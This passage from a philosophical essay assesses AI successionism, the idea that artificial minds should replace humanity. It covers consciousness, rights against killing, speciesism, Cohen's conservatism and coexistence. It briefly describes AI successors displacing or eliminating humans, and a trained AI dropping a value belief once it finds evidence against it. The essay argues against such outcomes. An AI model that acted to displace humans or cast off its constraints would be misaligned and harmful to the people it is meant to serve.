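Shiller's case, like Rees's, depends on the successors having experiences, and no amount of ability proves that they do. After the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with it" if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But a library also preserves human writing, and few people would think a world of unread books was good. If the AIs feel nothing, they would be more like that library than like our children.

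Shiller sketches a reason to expect artificial consciousness. Neurons control what we do, and artificial substitutes can increasingly do what neurons do. If engineers assembled enough of them in the right structure, the result would act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it also felt as we do. This argument is fairly persuasive for a machine that copies a brain in detail, but less so for a system that learns to produce the same sentences in some other way, because that system may resemble us only in what it says. Shiller says it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created artificial minds, but he warns opponents not to rely on this doubt alone, since science might remove it.

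Consciousness isn't enough either, because a mind could be brilliant, conscious and miserable. Klotz compares creating a conscious AI to becoming a parent, and argues that we would have to ask whether existing was in the AI's own interest. In line 2, Shiller assumes that designers will be able to choose a mind's traits and will choose them for its benefit. But a company usually designs a product to benefit its customers. An assistant that dreaded making mistakes might be more careful than a contented one, and if so, its maker would have a commercial reason not to investigate closely how it felt.

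Experience may not be the only thing that matters about a successor. *Artificial Persons* (2026) holds that Rawls's two capacities, for a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, matter about as much as sentience. It finds that current AI systems lack both. Language models understand a lot about morality, for example, but nobody yet knows how to turn this understanding into wise action. The paper expects future systems to acquire the two capacities, and recommends that researchers measure progress towards them directly instead of relying on general tests of ability.

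What follows from this uncertainty is less clear. Suppose that the human future is worth 100 points. Replacement would be worth 1,000 points if the successors were conscious and happy, nothing if they felt nothing, and minus 1,000 if they were conscious and wretched. Suppose also that the successors would have a 50% chance of being conscious and, if they were, a 90% chance of living good lives. The expected value of replacing humanity now is 0.5 × (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000), or 400 points. A person who cares only about expected value would therefore accept the gamble, although it has a 55% chance of making the future worse.

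But she would do even better to find out first. If people waited until they knew, and went ahead only if the successors would be conscious and happy, the expected value would be 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 100, or 505 points. Waiting would sacrifice little of a future that may last millions of years, whereas nobody could reverse a bad replacement. So uncertainty gives even enthusiasts a strong reason to wait and investigate, but it doesn't show that replacement would be wrong if the successors would be conscious and happy.

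### A better outcome and a permissible act

Even if everyone agreed that a world of artificial beings would contain far more happiness than ours, it wouldn't follow that anyone may create that world.

A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor in the waiting room whose organs would save all five. The outcome would arguably be better if the visitor died and the five lived, since four more people would survive. But almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not kill him. He has a claim not to be killed, and other people's needs don't cancel it. Most moral views other than the strictest utilitarianism include such claims.

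*Absolutist AI* (2023) applies the distinction to replacement. It describes a case in which the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier, producing 100,000 times as much happiness. It holds that a small number of engineers would still have no right to create technology aimed at destroying people's lives and communities. There may also be a procedural objection. Voters don't let elected officials do whatever they calculate to be best, and it would be odd to give engineers more freedom than that with a technology that affects everyone.

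The distinction also matters for how people build AI. Developers could try to make an AI safe by training it to believe that any group of humans is worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. *Absolutist AI* points out that if the belief is false, a clever AI may find evidence against it and abandon it. A rule against killing people that doesn't depend on how much anyone is worth would be safer. The AI could then conclude that replacing humans would be an improvement and still not do it.

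People have a claim to more than staying alive. A machine civilisation could displace humans without killing anyone, by buying up farmland and electricity until people could no longer afford children. Whether this would wrong them depends on how it happened. A family that willingly sells its farm at a fair price has no complaint, but a family that has to sell because machines have bid up the price of food does, even if the new owners are happier.

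Shiller agrees with much of this, since he rules out force. But ruling out force may defeat his conclusion. Estimates of how many people a species like ours needs to avoid dying out from inbreeding range from about 150 to 40,000. If only one in 100,000 of today's 8.3 billion people wanted to continue the human line, that would be 83,000 people, about twice the highest estimate. So voluntary extinction would require nearly everyone to agree, in every generation until the last. Without force or heavy pressure, the Artificial Replacement Thesis is in practice a proposal that most people have fewer children.

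### Going extinct and being extinct

Even an entirely voluntary extinction might be bad. It is easier to see why people disagree about this if we separate *going* extinct from *being* extinct, as we separate dying from being dead. A person may dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both.

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction through mass killing would be terrible. It might be worse than other disasters with as many victims, because people could no longer comfort one another with the thought that life would go on. People disagree about whether the absence of humans would still be bad once the process of extinction was over.

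Some philosophers think we have no duty to create happy beings. Jan Narveson held that if everybody freely decided not to have children, the species would end, but nobody would be harmed and nobody would break a duty. On this view, a peaceful replacement of humanity by happy machines would not be bad, but we would have no duty to bring it about, because the machines would miss nothing if nobody made them.

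Others think being extinct would be a further loss, and possibly the greatest one. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, considered a universal refusal to have children the worst crime conceivable, because of the happiness it would prevent. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy the human future.

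Such arguments may not defend humanity, though they seem to. If the loss consists only of future happiness, happier machines would more than make up for it, and Sidgwick's reasoning would then support Shiller. If it also includes things like scientific discovery and moral choice, the machines might make up for that too. Nick Bostrom has defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By these definitions, machines could replace all of us without causing human extinction. Two people who both say "we must prevent human extinction" may therefore disagree about whether machines should replace us.

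A third group thinks human extinction would be better than survival, usually because life contains so much suffering. The South African philosopher David Benatar holds this view, but he rejects killing and accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Advocates of replacement agree that the world could be better without us, but their reason is that something better could take our place. Almost nobody in this debate defends a violent takeover, however good the world would be afterwards.

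### Page's accusation and Williams's aliens

Besides defending people's rights, critics of successionism often say that they simply care more about human beings. Vox reports that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing with him that we should let digital minds take over. Speciesism, a word that deliberately echoes "racism", means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Page's charge doesn't apply to anyone who objects to replacement because it would kill people, since that is a reason to protect any being with a claim to its life. But it does apply to people who would prefer a human future to an equally peaceful and much happier artificial one.

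The best-known defence of a preference for our own species is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains and defends. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which things are important or unimportant. Humans matter more *to us*, and he thinks this needs no cosmic justification. Critics of speciesism usually say that we should care about properties such as rationality or sentience instead of species. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we care about them, then human beings matter for the same reason, since we care about them too. If they are "simply better", the critic is relying on the same cosmic scale she accuses others of believing in.

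Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude, with good reason by their own standards, that the world would be better if they removed our prejudices and cultural peculiarities, or removed us. He thinks people who reject the human prejudice would have no principled way to resist, and might become collaborators. The only question left then, he says, is "Which side are you on?" He ends by saying there are "many things to loathe about human beings", but that their sense of belonging together as a species isn't one of them.

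Peter Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks we should accept the removal of our species if it really were the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, though he finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever conclude that it was. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, further objects that a person who thinks humans are *not* more important than other beings can also be speaking from a human point of view, and that she doesn't need support from the cosmos any more than Williams does.

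This objection seems right. If all values start from what humans care about, sympathy for other kinds of mind is one of those values, and it competes with loyalty to our own kind on equal terms. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity needn't be a mistake, but not how much weight to give it, and Grau is careful not to claim otherwise.

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post from a group that defends experiments on animals, considers a similar alien visit. It argues that truly moral visitors would adopt a principle of not interfering with less advanced civilisations, since even human science-fiction writers have thought of one. That is too optimistic about anyone who believes in maximising total happiness. Still, a successor as wise and good as Faggella hopes for might well decline to push us aside, and if it were eager to do so, we would have some reason to doubt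 that it was worthy.

### Who counts as human?

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends only on genes and on who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't treat them differently, so he concludes that species isn't what we care about.

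Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics. The silicon half of the population would still count as human in this sense, because they are our neighbours and have grown up, married and mourned among us. This is a good answer, but successionists can use it as well. If silicon people could be human in the sense that matters, artificial beings who shared our lives for long enough might become "one of us" too. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to welcome them, but not a reason for the rest of us to make way for them.

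### Families and existing treasures

Some opponents of succession compare loyalty to humanity with love for a family. A woman prefers her brother to a stranger with the same qualities, and she wouldn't agree to have him killed or sterilised so that somebody cleverer, kinder and happier could replace him. She doesn't have to claim that he is the best man available, or that anyone else should love him most. In the same way, people can want their own descendants to inherit the Earth without believing that humans are the best possible beings.

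Family loyalty has limits, and so does loyalty to our own kind. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not take the stranger's kidney to save his daughter. Similarly, we may decline to create artificial beings who would replace us, because nobody suffers from not being created. But once such beings exist and can suffer, preferring our own kind wouldn't entitle us to enslave or torture them. The comparison with family therefore supports favoring humans most strongly before the successors are built.

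In a posthumous 2011 essay on conservatism, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a defence that doesn't depend on family feeling. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Suppose a museum could burn a fine painting and use the ashes to make a slightly finer one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would do it. Cohen thought she would be treating the painting as a mere container for value, when we cherish the painting itself.

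Cohen's view applies naturally to replacement. In line 4 of his argument, Shiller treats land and energy as limited resources, and lives as more or less efficient uses of them. On Cohen's view, this misses a reason for wanting humanity to continue, with its particular languages, jokes and unfinished arguments, whether or not it is the most efficient use of those resources. The reason isn't speciesist, because it would apply just as well to an old forest, or to a valuable civilisation of machines that somebody proposed to delete in favour of a newer model.

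Cohen didn't think this reason always outweighs others, and he didn't want to conserve injustice. A large enough gain could justify losing something valuable, and Shiller claims the gain from replacement would be enormous. So Cohen's view makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. Shiller might add that no individual human survives for long anyway, so there isn't a "painting" to preserve. But a language can last for a thousand years even though none of its speakers do, and people mourn when it dies.

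### Does loyalty to humanity resemble racism?

People have defended terrible things by saying they only wanted to preserve their own kind. Supporters of Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, which banned marriages between white people and others, said this. Grau reports that Williams knew how often appeals to ethnic loyalty come with lies and violence. A comment on a LessWrong essay, *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, makes the related charge that preferring humans merely because they already exist is itself a form of "might makes right".

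Williams saw a difference between racism and loyalty to humanity. Racists who try to justify themselves usually give further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, and these turn out to be excuses. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. Savulescu answered that racists could equally well stop making excuses and treat race as a basic reason. They could, but they would be no better for it, so the difference is one of human psychology and doesn't show that loyalty to humanity is free of prejudice.

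A better test is what a loyalty demands of others. The Virginia law took rights away from people who already existed and wanted to marry. If humans denied a suffering artificial mind any relief because it wasn't human, they would be doing much the same thing, and the comparison with racism would hold. It would also hold for a government that gave human citizens every advantage over artificial ones with equal moral status, since we expect officials to be impartial in ways we don't expect of parents.

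The comparison with racism fails when a group asks only not to disappear. Suppose researchers found that Danes were much happier than Belgians and used fewer resources, and somebody proposed that Belgians gradually die out so that Danes could have the land. Belgians who objected would not be racists. Most of us would think the proposal was badly wrong, however gentle the method and however large the gap in happiness. Shiller's thesis has the same form as this proposal. He warns that attachment to our own existence leads to biases like racism, but in this example the advocate of replacement is the one who ranks whole peoples and asks the lower-ranked one to die out.

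The comment about might is right that existing gives humans an advantage. But it also means they can be wronged, because the eight billion people alive today can lose a home or a child in a way that someone who has never been born can't. The commenter is also right that anyone who says what makes a future valuable must admit that replacing humans *could* turn out to be best by that standard. An opponent of replacement can consistently admit this if they hold that an act can be impermissible even when it leads to a better outcome.

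Some critics reject successionism without appealing to partiality towards humans. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* addresses readers who care about intelligence in any form and regard a preference for humans as bias. It argues that they should favour humanity too, because AI probably lacks the instincts that a lasting civilisation needs. This avoids the charge of speciesism, but it makes humanity's claim depend on a forecast about AI, and the argument would fail if engineers gave AI those instincts.

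### Room for both

Most of these arguments assume that we have to choose between humans and artificial minds. Suppose the world has a million units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and contains 50 points of well-being, while an artificial life uses 1 unit and contains 80.

| Share for humans | Humans | Artificial minds | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0 | 5 million |
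| 5% | 5,000 | 950,000 | 76.25 million |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 80 million |

Moving from an all-human world to an all-artificial one gains 75 million points. Leaving 5% of the resources to humans still gains 71.25 million, or 95% as much. So even with figures that strongly favour the machines, nearly all the gain comes from creating happy artificial minds rather than from removing the humans.

In reality, keeping humans might require giving up far less. Machines don't need air or soil, so they don't need the Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Humans could keep all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and artificial minds elsewhere in the solar system could use almost all the rest. Shiller himself concedes that we might keep some human communities for the sake of diversity. If keeping a few humans would sacrifice little, it is hard to see why we should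 keep only a token number.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about extinction, thinks this is wishful. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which superior beings would live alongside us, from a "replacement view", on which they would take our place. Torres applies the distinction to successors of every kind, including humans who upload their minds to computers, and points out that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism still want such digital descendants to take over. Torres expects coexistence to give way quickly to replacement, because the new rulers would have no reason to keep biological humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted for other purposes.

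This prediction may well be correct, and it is a serious reason not to build such beings carelessly. But it describes what powerful successors would do, not what would be best, so people who want AI successors because those successors would have happy lives can't use it to argue that humans *ought* to disappear. Successors that would destroy us to gain the last few per cent are hardly the caring and respectful creatures that Shiller describes.

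A strict maximiser could still insist on the extra few per cent, because 80 million is more than 76.25 million. But she would have to apply the same rule to the artificial minds. As soon as someone designed a mind with 81 points of well-being that used the same resources, the million happy beings who had replaced us would have to be replaced too.
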